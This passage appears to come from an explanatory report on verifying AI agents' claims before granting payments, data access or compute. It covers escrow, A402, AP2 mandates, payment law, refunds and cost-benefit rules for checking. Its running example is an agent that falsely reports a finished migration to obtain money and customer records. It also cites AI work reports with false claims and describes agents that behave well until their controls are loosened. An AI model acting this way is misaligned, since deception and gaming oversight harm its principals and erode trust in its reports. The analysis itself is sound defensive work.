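| The buyer's acceptance or an arbiter's ruling | Until the ruling | Freelance work |

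If the seller's own statement releases the money, the escrow still depends on an unverified claim. The release agent had already told the company that the migration was finished, and it could have signed a statement saying so. If it had signed at 15:00 on Monday, the escrow could have paid out within minutes, and the company would have had until 15:00 on Thursday to challenge the payment. Those three days would help only if the company checked the new system, which it could have done before paying.

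A signed record from the seller's system is only slightly better evidence. The payment operator runs a connector, a program that reads the seller's system and signs what it reports. Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that the record, like any attestation, doesn't prove that the claim is true. But it fixes the claim at a particular time so that nobody can change it later, and a buyer who finds that an airline never issued a ticket can then show that the claim was false.

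The company would have been safest with an escrow that paid the seller only after the company accepted the work. The company would have found no data in the new system and refused to release the money. This kind of escrow is riskier for an honest seller, because a buyer could refuse to accept good work and reclaim the money when the escrow expires, unless an arbiter rules first.

Recovering the money after a payout also depends partly on the seller's honesty. The seller's system calculates how much the buyer can get back under its refund rules, and the payment operator refunds that amount. The draft assumes the system reports this amount accurately. A fraudulent seller could set it to report that nothing is refundable, and the buyer would then need an arbiter to overrule it. The refund window normally lasts at least 30 days, but if the buyer misses the much shorter challenge period, the rest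 of the window may not help much against a dishonest seller.

Nobody has yet measured how the protocol performs in use. The argument that sellers never commit to a sale against money the buyer can take back holds only if payouts arrive within *M*. Mohammadkhani and colleagues plan thousands of test purchases with deliberate faults, such as network failures and duplicate requests, but the August draft reports no results.

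### Paying only for work that software can prove

Li and colleagues designed A402 to remove the seller's word from the decision altogether, at least for some digital services. The buyer first locks money in a payment channel, an arrangement in which two parties make many payments between themselves and record only the opening and final balances on a blockchain. Each purchase then works like this:

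1. The buyer's side sends a request and sets aside the price.
2. The seller runs the service inside secure hardware, which can prove that it is running approved code.
3. The hardware encrypts the result with a secret key and produces an incomplete payment signature that only the same key can complete.
4. The buyer's side checks the incomplete signature and approves the payment.
5. The seller reveals the key to collect the money, and the buyer uses the key to decrypt the result.

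The seller must reveal the key to collect the payment, which the buyer must approve before reading the result. If the seller never answers the request, the buyer can use the money again after a set time.

This works for services that consist of running a known program and returning its output, such as a database query or a calculation. The proof covers what the program did, not whether its output is useful, so a weather service could prove that it ran its forecasting program but not that the forecast is accurate. The buyer also pays before it can read the result, so it needs to choose the right program in advance.

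A migration would qualify only in part. Secure hardware could prove that an approved migration program had run, but not that the data had reached the company's new system, which is outside that hardware. A402 would not have saved the 180 dollars of computing time either, because it protects buyers from cloud providers that charge for work they haven't done. In this case the provider did the work, but for an agent that should never have had the credit.

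In tests, A402 completed requests in 0.34 to 0.37 seconds, and more than half of that time was a fixed delay that simulated the service. Li and colleagues put the blockchain fees for 100 requests on Ethereum at $3.35, compared with $95.02 for x402. A buyer would save much less on a cheaper blockchain such as Base, which x402 supports and where Shopify puts a typical fee at under a cent. The tests ran on a single server and private test networks, so they show that the payment steps are fast but not how well the system works with real services. The design also assumes that nobody can break into the secure hardware or read secrets that leak from it.

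Even reliable proof of what an agent did may not settle a dispute. *ADRP* (2026), a proposal for resolving disputes between agents, cites data from the online arbitration service Kleros, where about 40% of cases were about an ambiguous specification rather than whether someone had acted. A company that pays for "a completed migration" should specify beforehand which records must be in the new system and how it will check them.

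### What a signed mandate proves

Another approach is to record exactly what the buyer agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two kinds: a Checkout Mandate, which shows the merchant that the agent may make a purchase, and a Payment Mandate, which shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it.

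A user who is present for the purchase can approve the final mandate directly. Otherwise, the user signs an "open" mandate that sets limits in advance, and the agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a particular purchase. The merchant and payment companies check that the closed mandate stays within the user's limits. These checks have to run in ordinary code, because a language model might be persuaded to ignore a limit.

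Suppose the company's purchasing agent had an open mandate to pay up to 2,000 dollars to the real supplier. If the release agent asked for payment to its operator's account, the payment should fail the check, and the company would keep its money. If the mandate named no supplier, the same payment could pass, because it would be within the limits the company had signed.

A mandate can help in a dispute because the seller also signs the details of the sale, so the company could prove what the seller had promised, though not that the migration took place. The mandate is also good evidence that the company authorised the payment, so the company would do better to argue that the seller hadn't delivered than that the payment was unauthorised. AP2 specifies how to verify the signed records after a dispute arises, but leaves others to resolve it.

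The system could still change as standards bodies work on it. Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and a related system, Verifiable Intent, to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, expects both systems to improve dispute resolution by giving all parties the same evidence of what a user approved.

### US law on authorised payments

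US payment law deals mostly with whether the customer authorised a payment. The release agent's company authorised the 2,000 dollars, although because of a lie. The company would therefore usually have a claim against the seller but not against its own bank.

The rules differ by type of payment. Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumer accounts. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a summary by the law firm Goodwin, explains that the law presumes a transfer is authorised if the consumer gave an agent the credentials to make it, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer wanted. This can change once the consumer tells the bank that the agent no longer has permission, so a consumer who withdraws an agent's access should notify the bank as well as revoke the agent's token.

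Under Regulation Z, which covers consumer credit cards, a payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent has apparent authority when the principal's own conduct leads others to reasonably believe that the agent may act on the principal's behalf. For example, a cardholder who lets an agent shop freely for months may have trouble showing that its latest purchase was unauthorised, even if they had privately told it to stop.

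Apparent authority matters for the release agent too, because the company might hope to hold the real supplier responsible for the agent's promises. Under general agency law, an agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it. The company would need to show that the supplier itself did something that made the agent look genuine, such as listing the agent on its website.

Credit cards give consumers a second protection, which is more useful against a false claim of completion. A consumer can dispute a purchase that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, even if the consumer authorised the payment. Goodwin notes that the card issuer must credit the consumer after a reasonable investigation, and that in practice the merchant bears the loss. The rule could hurt honest merchants, since a customer who merely dislikes an agent's choice may be tempted to call it a failure to deliver.

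The release agent's company is not a consumer. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in much the same form, covers commercial payment orders and all wire transfers. If a bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to accept the payment, even if nobody authorized it. A company that paid the release agent by wire would have little chance of recovering the money from its bank.

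It is less clear who pays when a buyer's own agent goes beyond its instructions. Goodwin regards this question as largely settled between customers and banks, but not between customers and the companies that provide the agents. Courts would have to decide those cases on what the user said, what the agent did with it and what records survive.

### Card network rules and the UK position

Card networks add their own rules. Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). Under Visa's requirements, as Goodwin describes them, a company that provides paying agents must register with the network, verify and authenticate the user's instructions, enforce limits that match those instructions and keep records of each transaction. These duties should reduce disputes about what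 a user approved. They don't require the provider to check a seller's claim that work is finished, and a provider that follows them can still face claims from its own customers.

American Express went further on 14 April 2026, when it promised to protect eligible customers from charges that result from an agent's error. The customer would have to use a registered agent, and the agent would have to send American Express the customer's authenticated instructions. Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error to unlock trust* gives the example of a customer who asks for a quiet hotel room and gets one beside a busy street.

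American Express' *The next generation of commerce* described this cover as coming "in the future" and listed the specification for registering agents as unfinished. The published description also doesn't specify whether believing a seller's lie would count as an agent's error. The hotel booking went wrong because the buyer's agent chose badly. If a purchasing agent instead paid for a migration because of a convincing false report, American Express might treat the loss as fraud by the seller.

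The UK Treasury has signalled that its modernised payment rules will address payments by agents, and the financial regulator is expected to issue guidance, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), a record of a discussion held on 16 June. Some participants said the law has no recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, while others thought existing law could adapt, as it has to automated trading. One of their examples was an agent with a £200 limit that finds a suitable product for £202. Until new rules settle such questions, a UK buyer should rely on a clear contract and a payment method that allows disputes.

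Participants also heard that x402 had reportedly handled more than 150 million transactions but that its use had since fallen considerably. Regulators may therefore have some time to write rules before agents make many large purchases this way.

### Collecting a refund

A right to a refund is worth only what the buyer can collect. An irreversible stablecoin payment doesn't remove a buyer's legal rights, so the release agent's company could still sue for its 2,000 dollars. But it would have to find the agent's operator, win the case and find money to collect. If the operator had only 500 dollars left, the company would recover that plus its 320 dollars of unspent credit, about 33% of the original 2,500 dollars.

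A card dispute avoids much of the difficulty of recovering money because the buyer deals with its own card issuer and doesn't have to track down the merchant. The Commerce Payments Protocol lets a refund come from the seller, another account belonging to the seller, or the payment operator, but the refund still depends on one of them providing the money.

Under the Agentic Settlement Protocol, a refund comes first from the seller's payout account, then from a reserve withheld from the seller's earlier sales, then from sales income the seller has not yet received, and finally from the payment operator's own pool. Suppose the seller is the release agent's operator, and it has emptied its payout account before an arbiter orders a refund of 2,000 dollars. If the reserve holds 200 dollars and the seller is still owed 1,000 from sales, the payment operator pays the remaining 800. The company is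 fully refunded, and the payment operator has to pursue the seller for the 800.

The pool could run out if many sellers failed at once, so the draft limits how much each seller can leave uncovered. A seller's uncovered exposure is

refundable sales − reserve − delayed income

If buyers can still get refunds on 60,000 dollars of a seller's sales, and the seller has 6,000 in reserve and 24,000 in delayed income, the pool might have to pay up to 30,000. The payment operator must refuse new sales that would take the seller over its limit. It must also count each offer toward the limit as soon as the seller makes it. Otherwise, a seller with 90,000 dollars of exposure and a limit of 100,000 could make a hundred offers of 1,000 dollars at once, each of which would pass the check, and end up with 190,000 dollars of exposure.

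These limits protect buyers only if the payment operator sets them sensibly and the pool holds the money. The draft leaves open how financial regulators would classify the pool. It also lets vetted sellers choose to be paid as soon as the buyer authorises a purchase, in which case the buyer would depend on the reserve from the start.

Before paying an unfamiliar agent, the company should establish which legal person receives the money and who would fund a refund. A good ERC-8004 rating doesn't establish either. If the company can't find out, it should assume it won't recover the money when deciding whether to pay.

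## When is it acceptable to spend irrecoverably before checking a claim?

It can make sense to spend money that can't be recovered before checking the claim behind it when the amount is small, the claim is almost certainly true, or the check would cost more than it saves. A grantor can compare these quantities with a simple rule, which also applies to access and computing time.

### Deriving the rule

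An agent makes a claim and asks for a grant. The grantor can grant the request at once, check the claim first, or refuse. The best choice depends on six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the claim is true
- *B*, the benefit of granting a true claimant's request
- *L*, the loss if the claim is false, before any recovery
- *r*, the recoverable share of that loss
- *c*, the cost of a reliable check
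- *d*, the benefit lost by delaying a true claimant during the check

| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Grant now | *pB* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*L* |
| Check first | *p*(*B* − *d*) − *c* |
| Refuse | 0 |

Subtracting the second result from the first shows that granting now is at least as good as checking first when

(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*L* ≤ *c* + *pd*

The left side is the average loss from granting without a check, and the right side is the average cost of checking. Granting must also be at least as good as refusing, so *pB* must be at least as large as the left side.

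Suppose a seller's agent asks for 10,000 dollars in advance. The buyer thinks the agent's claim is 95% likely to be true, a check costs 20 dollars, and delaying a true claimant costs 100 dollars. Checking then costs an average of 20 + 0.95 × 100 = 115 dollars. If the payment is irreversible, paying without a check loses an average of 500 dollars, so the buyer should check first. If the buyer could recover 90% of the money, the average loss would be only 50 dollars, and the buyer should pay now. The two choices are equally good when the recoverable share, *r*, is 0.77.

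If *r* is 0.9, paying now also requires a benefit of at least 53 dollars from a true claimant. That is likely here because even a delay costs 100 dollars. When the payment is irreversible, checking is worthwhile only if the benefit is above about 121 dollars. Below that, the buyer should refuse without checking.

The release agent's company could have looked for its data in the new system for perhaps 10 dollars in staff time, and paying an hour later would have cost it nothing. The agent would have had to be at least 99.5% sure that the migration was finished to justify an irreversible payment of 2,000 dollars without looking.

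One call to the supplier would have checked the claim behind the deployment token, the customer records and the computing credit. The company should therefore compare the cost of the call with the possible losses from all three grants together. If it considered each grant separately, it might skip a check that was worth making.

### When the estimates are wrong

The recoverable share depends on whether the grantor notices a false claim in time. If a buyer can recover 90% of a payment but notices only 80% of false claims before the refund deadline, the effective share is 72%. That is below the break-even of 77%, so the buyer in the example should check first after all.

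Checks can be wrong too. If a check misses a share *m* of false claims and wrongly rejects a share *f* of true ones, granting now is at least as good when

(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)(1 − *m*)*L* ≤ *c* + *pd* + *pf*(*B* − *d*)

In the irreversible example, a check that misses half of all false claims costs $115 and still prevents an average loss of $250. If it also rejects a tenth of honest claimants, each of whom would have brought a $1,000 benefit, its cost rises to about $200, which is still less than the loss it prevents. But a check that misses more than 77% of false claims costs more than it saves, even if it never rejects an honest claimant.

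The buyer rarely knows *p*, but it only needs to know whether *p* is high enough. Rearranging the original rule gives the minimum:

*p* ≥ ((1 − *r*)*L* − *c*) / ((1 − *r*)*L* + *d*)

The threshold for paying without checking is 98.8% for the irreversible payment and 89.1% when the buyer can recover 90%. If the buyer believes that *p* is between 85% and 97%, the second case is unclear, and a cautious buyer would assume 85% and check. Bayrak, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, study a related problem, in which someone must decide whom to check without knowing how likely different values are.

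Few published experiments measure how often agents make false claims, so they give limited help with estimating *p*. Work reports are an exception. Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim in more than a third of the reports they sampled. Some of those claims were minor, but a *p* of 95% would be too high for a report that says only that a job is done.

Averages are also a poor guide to catastrophic losses. A 5% chance of losing 10,000 dollars and a one in 10,000 chance of losing 5 million both have an average loss of 500 dollars, but the second could bankrupt a company. A grantor should decide the largest loss it could survive and check every claim that could lead to a larger one if false, however likely the claim is to be true. Few grantors could reliably tell whether a claim is 99.9% or 99.99% likely to be true, though the average loss is ten times as large at 99.9%. *L*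 should also include harm to other people, such as the customers whose records the release agent read, even if the grantor would never have to compensate them.

The rule can fail badly when one party controls many claimants. Suppose a cloud service gives every new agent 5 dollars of computing credit, a check costs 1 dollar, and 90% of applicants are honest. The average loss per applicant is 50 cents, so under the rule the service should skip the check. Then an attacker registers 10,000 Sybil identities and collects 50,000 dollars. If the service has 1,000 other applicants, only about 8% of the total are honest, and the average loss rises to 4.59 dollars.

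Limiting what each unverified agent receives does not cap the service's total loss, because an attacker can register more agents. The service also needs a limit on the total it gives to all unverified agents. An attacker could still use up that total and leave nothing for honest newcomers, so the service should let agents that pass a check receive resources outside the limit.

Even without Sybil identities, a lenient rule can attract liars. Suppose 95 of the buyer's 100 claimants are honest and the buyer can recover 90% of each payment, so it stops checking. If seven more liars hear about this and apply, the honest share falls to 88.8%, and checking becomes the better choice again. The buyer should therefore use the *p* it expects after claimants learn its policy. It could also check a random sample of claims to detect when the share of liars rises.

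### Waiting for information

A grantor can sometimes wait for information to arrive on its own. Economists studied this problem for irreversible environmental damage. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can lower its net benefit and justify restricting it. Henry reached a related result the same year. For example, someone who delays building a dam can still build it later, but can't recover the valley once it is flooded, even if it proves valuable.

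Quasi-option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) applied the same reasoning to business investment. A firm should commit irreversibly to a project only when waiting would cost more than the expected value of the information it would gain.

In the example of the 10,000 dollar payment, suppose the seller will publish a list of its authorised agents tomorrow. On average, waiting costs the buyer 95 dollars in lost benefit and saves 500 dollars. Waiting is worthwhile even if the list might not appear, provided the chance that it does is above 19%. But if the buyer could recover 90% of the payment, waiting would save only 50 dollars, and the buyer should pay today. The list would be just as informative, but less useful to a buyer who could recover most of the money lost to a mistake.

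OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if no further information can resolve the uncertainty. A grantor should therefore be able to name what it is waiting for. The real supplier happened to call 20 minutes after the company issued the release agent's token, but the company had no reason to expect that call. A sensible policy would have been to call the supplier rather than wait to hear from it.

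Sometimes the grantor learns nothing about a claim until it commits resources. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier uses the release of genetically modified organisms to show that the case for waiting can then disappear. Similarly, a company might not be able to check an agent's claim that it can handle the company's unusual data until the agent tries. The best response is usually to commit just enough to learn something, such as by paying for a small trial.

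The classic argument for waiting is about an all-or-nothing choice. It can fail when the decision is how much to commit, though *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had generally recognised.

### Choosing between agents that all want the job

When several agents compete for one grant, each has a reason to exaggerate, and checking every claim may be expensive. In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) worked out the best policy for a grantor that can check claims at a cost but can't charge the claimants. Their examples include a government choosing a town for a hospital and a funding agency choosing a researcher.

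The grantor picks one claimant in advance as the favoured agent and sets a threshold. Each claimant's net value is the value it reports minus the cost of checking it. If every claimant except the favoured agent has a net value below the threshold, the favoured agent gets the grant and the grantor checks nobody. Otherwise the grantor checks the claimant with the highest net value and gives it the grant only if its report is true.

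Suppose a company has one job to give, each agent would produce a value anywhere between 0 and 1,000 dollars with equal probability, and a check costs 20 dollars. For a favoured agent with value *t*, Ben-Porath and colleagues find the threshold by solving

average of *t* = average of the larger of *t* and *t*\* − *c*

for *t*\*, and then subtracting *c* from *t*\*. Here the average of *t* is 500. If *t*\* is 200, the larger of *t* and 200 averages 520, and subtracting the 20 dollar check gives 500 again. So *t*\* is 200 and the threshold is 180. If no rival claims to be worth more than 200 dollars, the company should give the job to its favoured agent without a check.

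This policy gives nobody a reason to lie. A rival can get the job only by passing a check, and the favoured agent can get it without a check only when its rivals' claims are low, which its own claim can't affect. A grantor can borrow this idea more generally by saving its checks for cases where the agent's own claim would change the decision. In exchange for fewer checks, the company sometimes gives the job to an agent that isn't the best one.

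The policy also rewards agents that are hard to check. If checking one agent costs 80 dollars instead of 20, its *t*\* is 400 and its threshold is 320, so it becomes the favoured agent. A rival that costs 20 dollars to check must claim more than 340 dollars to trigger a check. An operator could exploit this by keeping poor logs or hiding how its agent works. The company can prevent this by requiring usable records from every agent before the competition starts.

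Ben-Porath and colleagues assume that a check always reveals the truth and that the grantor can make it before giving anything away. Often a grantor learns the truth only after the agent has done the work, and can then take back only part of what it gave. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies this case. The grantor learns the winner's true value afterwards and can destroy a fraction *k* of the winner's benefit if the winner lied.

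If the grantor always chooses the highest claim, every agent claims the maximum, even if the grantor punishes every winner that lied. An agent with a low value has almost no chance of winning honestly, so it does better by lying and accepting the penalty. Agents with middling values then have to exaggerate to compete, and so do the best ones. Since all the claims are the same, the grantor can only choose at random.

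To keep claims honest, the grantor has to give weak claimants a real chance. A liar has the best claimant's chance of winning but keeps only 1 − *k* of the benefit. Honesty is therefore at least as good for a weak claimant when

chance of winning with an honest low claim ≥ (1 − *k*) × chance of winning with the highest claim

If the penalty removes 40% of the benefit, the weakest claimant's chance of winning must be at least 60% of the strongest claimant's. With enough claimants, the best policy is a lottery. The grantor asks each claimant whether its value is above a certain level, shortlists all that say yes and a random share of the others, and picks the winner at random from the shortlist.

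With values spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 dollars, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's formula puts the best average result at

1,000 / (1 + √(1 − *k*))

With a penalty that removes half of the benefit, the grantor gets 586 dollars, not much more than the 500 dollars from choosing at random. With a 90% penalty, it gets 760 dollars. Ten claimants are always enough to reach that figure, and adding more does not improve it. If the grantor could see the true values of those ten at no cost, it would get an average of 909 dollars.

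A grantor with weak penalties therefore gains little by inviting hundreds of unknown agents to bid. It would do better to improve its checks or increase the penalty for lying. The sellers in the Toolflation experiments faced no penalty, which is the worst case in this model.

### How large a deposit deters lying?

Random checks alone may not deter a claimant that loses nothing when caught lying. If a successful lie is worth 1,000 dollars and the grantor detects a quarter of lies in time to remove the gain, lying still earns an average of 750 dollars. The grantor can reduce that average by requiring a deposit that the claimant forfeits if its claim proves false.

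Let *g* be the gain from a successful lie, *q* the probability of detection and *D* the deposit. A liar earns *g* with probability 1 − *q* and loses *D* with probability *q*, so lying doesn't pay on average when

*D* > *g*(1 − *q*)/*q*

| Chance of detection | Deposit needed for a gain of 1,000 dollars |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 19,000 dollars |
| 25% | More than 3,000 dollars |
| 50% | More than 1,000 dollars |
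| 90% | More than 111 dollars |

These amounts apply only if a liar who is caught also loses the gain. If the liar keeps it, the deposit must exceed *g*/*q*, which is 4,000 dollars for a 25% chance of detection.

A deposit allows the grantor to check less often. If each check costs 20 dollars, checking one claim in four costs an average of 5 dollars per claim. Deposits cost honest claimants money, though. An operator that borrows 3,000 dollars for a deposit for a month at 10% a year pays 25 dollars in interest, and a 1% chance of wrongly losing the deposit costs it another 30 dollars on average. Deposits also require a trustworthy judge, because a grantor that judges claims itself could profit by calling true ones false.

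An AI agent usually has no money of its own, so its operator, its principal or a guarantor has to pay the deposit, preferably whichever of them can prevent the lie. A language model that misreports a test result probably isn't weighing a loss of 3,000 dollars against a gain of 1,000, but its operator can, and it is the operator that can test the agent and check its reports. For honest mistakes, the deposit works more like a warranty. A deposit may not deter an attacker who pays it with stolen money.

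If the operator can put up only 500 dollars, the grantor could offer a smaller grant or detect more lies. At a 25% detection rate, a 500 dollar deposit deters lies worth up to about 167 dollars, so the grant could be no larger than that. To keep the grant at 1,000 dollars, the grantor would need to detect at least two thirds of lies. If it can do neither, it should check the claim before granting anything. A deposit also works better against Sybil identities than a limit per agent, since someone with 10,000 identities would need to put up 10,000 deposits.

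### Small instalments, limits, delays and insurance

A grantor can also reduce the loss by changing how it makes the grant.

| Design | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Small instalments | Limits the loss to one instalment | An agent can behave well until a large one |
| Total spending limit | Limits the loss across all unverified agents | An attacker can use up the limit |
| Delayed execution | Lets the grantor cancel before the commit point | Someone has to look in time |
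| Prior approval | Uses a person as the check | The person may approve without reading |
| Insurance | Moves the loss to an insurer | The premium has to cover the average loss |

In the example of the irreversible payment, the buyer could pay 1,000 dollars as a trial, check the result for 20 dollars and then pay the rest. Losses from false claims would average 50 dollars per purchase, so the total with the check would be 70 dollars, compared with 115 for checking first. This works only if the check doesn't interrupt an honest seller and the trial would expose a dishonest one.

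Checking after every instalment is much more expensive. With ten instalments of 1,000 dollars and a check before each of the last nine, the checks and losses cost the buyer about 222 dollars on average. A single check at the start is cheaper if it can settle the claim. Repeated instalments are better when it can't, as with a promise to keep doing good work for a year. The last instalments shouldn't be the largest, or a dishonest operator could do the early work well and then disappear with the rest of the money.

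Spending limits suit grants that are too small to check individually. If the buyer limited irrecoverable advances to 1,000 dollars per unverified operator, an average loss of 50 dollars would not justify a 115 dollar check. The buyer would still have to identify operators well enough to tell whether two agents belonged to the same one.

Delaying an action can make it recoverable for a while without anyone having to return money or restore data. miclchen's *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* proposes putting a program between the agent and the services it uses. The program would allow harmless actions such as reading a file, hold others for review, and block the most serious until a person approves them. For example, an email would become a draft, and a deleted file would go to the trash.

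Delaying a grant saves little when most of the cost of checking comes from delay. In the example, checking costs 115 dollars, and 95 of that comes from delaying honest claimants. Holding their payments for the same length of time would cost the same 95 dollars. A delay is most useful when nobody needs the result immediately, as with most deletions. miclchen also points out that an agent may believe it has sent an email that is still waiting for review, and then send a follow-up that refers to it.

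Insurance doesn't make a false claim less likely, so an insurer would have to charge at least 500 dollars on average to cover the irreversible payment. The grantor would do better to spend 115 dollars on checking. Insurance makes more sense when no good check exists and the loss would be too large for the grantor to bear alone. But it could increase losses if insured grantors stop checking and liars notice. Insurers can reduce this risk by requiring checks.

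### Should review come before or after the action?

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, made an early case for letting agents act and reviewing the results afterwards. They argued against the usual practice at the time, which was to inspect a model's code or proposed action before running it, because code is hard to understand and people can often judge an outcome more easily than a plan. For safety, they relied on undoing unwanted actions and limiting the damage from any that can't be undone.

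GoEX, a system by Patil and colleagues, looks up a reverse action in a table when a user wants to undo something. If the table has none, a language model suggests one, and the system records whether it worked. They describe this as letting the model be wrong at most once. That is reasonable for a renamed file, but one failure could be too many for a company's only copy of a database. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to actions they know how to reverse.

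GoEX offers two ways to undo a change to a database. In the first, a language model writes the reverse operation, and the system tests it on a small imitation of the database before asking the user to confirm. In the second, the database holds the change open until the user decides whether to keep it. The second method guarantees that the user can undo the change, but it is slower and can make other users wait.

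GoEX limits damage by giving the agent only the credentials a task needs. If a user asks the agent to send a Slack message, it gets access to Slack but not to the user's bank. GoEX chooses the credentials by searching the request for the service's name, a crude method that developers can replace. Patil and colleagues present a design but don't measure how many mistakes reviewers would catch.

The best argument for later review is that the result is often better evidence than anything available beforehand. To check the migration in advance, the release agent's company would have had to read the agent's code and predict its effect on the data. Afterwards, the company only had to open the new system. Later review also lets honest agents work without waiting. STRATUS, the system that repairs cloud services, is evidence that later review can work, since it solved far more problems when it could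 undo failed repairs.

The company could have let the agent attempt the migration on a copy of its data and paid only after inspecting the result. This check would have been easy and would not have put the 2,000 dollars at risk.

Later review can't help when nobody can reverse an effect or make up for it. If an agent sends customer records to a stranger, a reviewer who discovers it the next day can only limit the consequences. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. It recommends stronger controls when actions are irreversible, the stakes are high, or the agent can do more on its own, such as choose its own tools. It also recommends checks before actions, during them and across several steps, because no single check catches everything.

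Even some of the actions GoEX gives as examples of undoable ones are less reversible than they look. Patil and colleagues suggest deleting a Slack message that an agent sent by mistake, but miclchen notes that anyone online may already have read it. A reviewer who sees only that the message is gone could wrongly conclude that it did no harm.

Patil and colleagues accept that later review isn't always better. They compare baking a cake, where it is probably best to taste the result, with producing an audit report, where it might be better to check the process. An audit report can look fine even if nobody did the audit, and an agent's report of its work can look fine even if the agent didn't do the work.

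The two approaches differ less when a service can show an action's result before making it permanent. Patil and colleagues call for more services to offer such "dry runs", which some cloud services already have. The reviewer can then judge an outcome instead of a plan, and the grantor can still refuse. Dry runs would work well for changes to files, databases and access rights, but would help less with payments and messages, whose effects depend on what the recipient does.

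For other actions, later review is better if the recoverable share is above the break-even point and someone will actually look at the result in time. Otherwise, the grantor should check first.

### Approval fatigue and emergencies

Prior approval works only if people read what they approve, and they may not if requests come as often as they would under Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility gate. If a tired reviewer catches only one false claim in five, the review prevents 100 dollars of the 500 dollar average loss in the example. The review costs 115 dollars, so the company would be better off without it.

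Reviewing actions in batches could reduce interruptions. miclchen imagines a recruiting agent that leaves 17 actions for review after an hour's work, including eight draft emails and three interview bookings. A person would skim them in three to five minutes and separately decide whether the agent may delete a candidate's file. These times are guesses, and skimming might miss a well-written email to the wrong person. Partnership on AI also warns that poorly adjusted monitoring can overwhelm people or miss serious failures, and that it can cost about as much as running the agents.

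Reducing the number of actions that need approval would help more. A company can do this by keeping backups, limiting what each agent can spend and reserving approval for actions it can't reverse. miclchen suggests starting new agents with tight controls and relaxing them as trust grows. But an operator planning one large fraud could have its agent behave well until its controls are relaxed, so a good record shouldn't exempt an agent from approval for its largest irreversible actions.

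Emergencies can justify acting before a check. Suppose an outage costs the buyer in the example 1,000 dollars an hour, an agent asks for 10,000 dollars to fix it, and a check would take an hour. Checking would cost the buyer 970 dollars on average, and paying at once would lose it 500 on average, so it should pay at once even if it could never get the money back. *The real option with an absorbing barrier* (Ha-Duong and Morel, 2003) analyses a similar choice, in which investing is irreversible but waiting could lose the opportunity altogether. A greater risk of losing the opportunity favours investing earlier.

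Liars have a reason to call a request urgent, because the rule then favours granting it without a check. The grantor should therefore treat urgency as another claim to verify. In an outage, the company's own monitoring can show whether a service is down and roughly what each hour of downtime costs, even if there is no time to check who the agent works for.

A company can also decide in advance what an agent may do in an emergency. It could let the agent restart a service or return to an earlier version of the software, since both are usually easy to reverse, but not let it delete data or send money. If the agent reports that only a deletion will end an outage, an employee should look at the evidence and decide whether to allow it.
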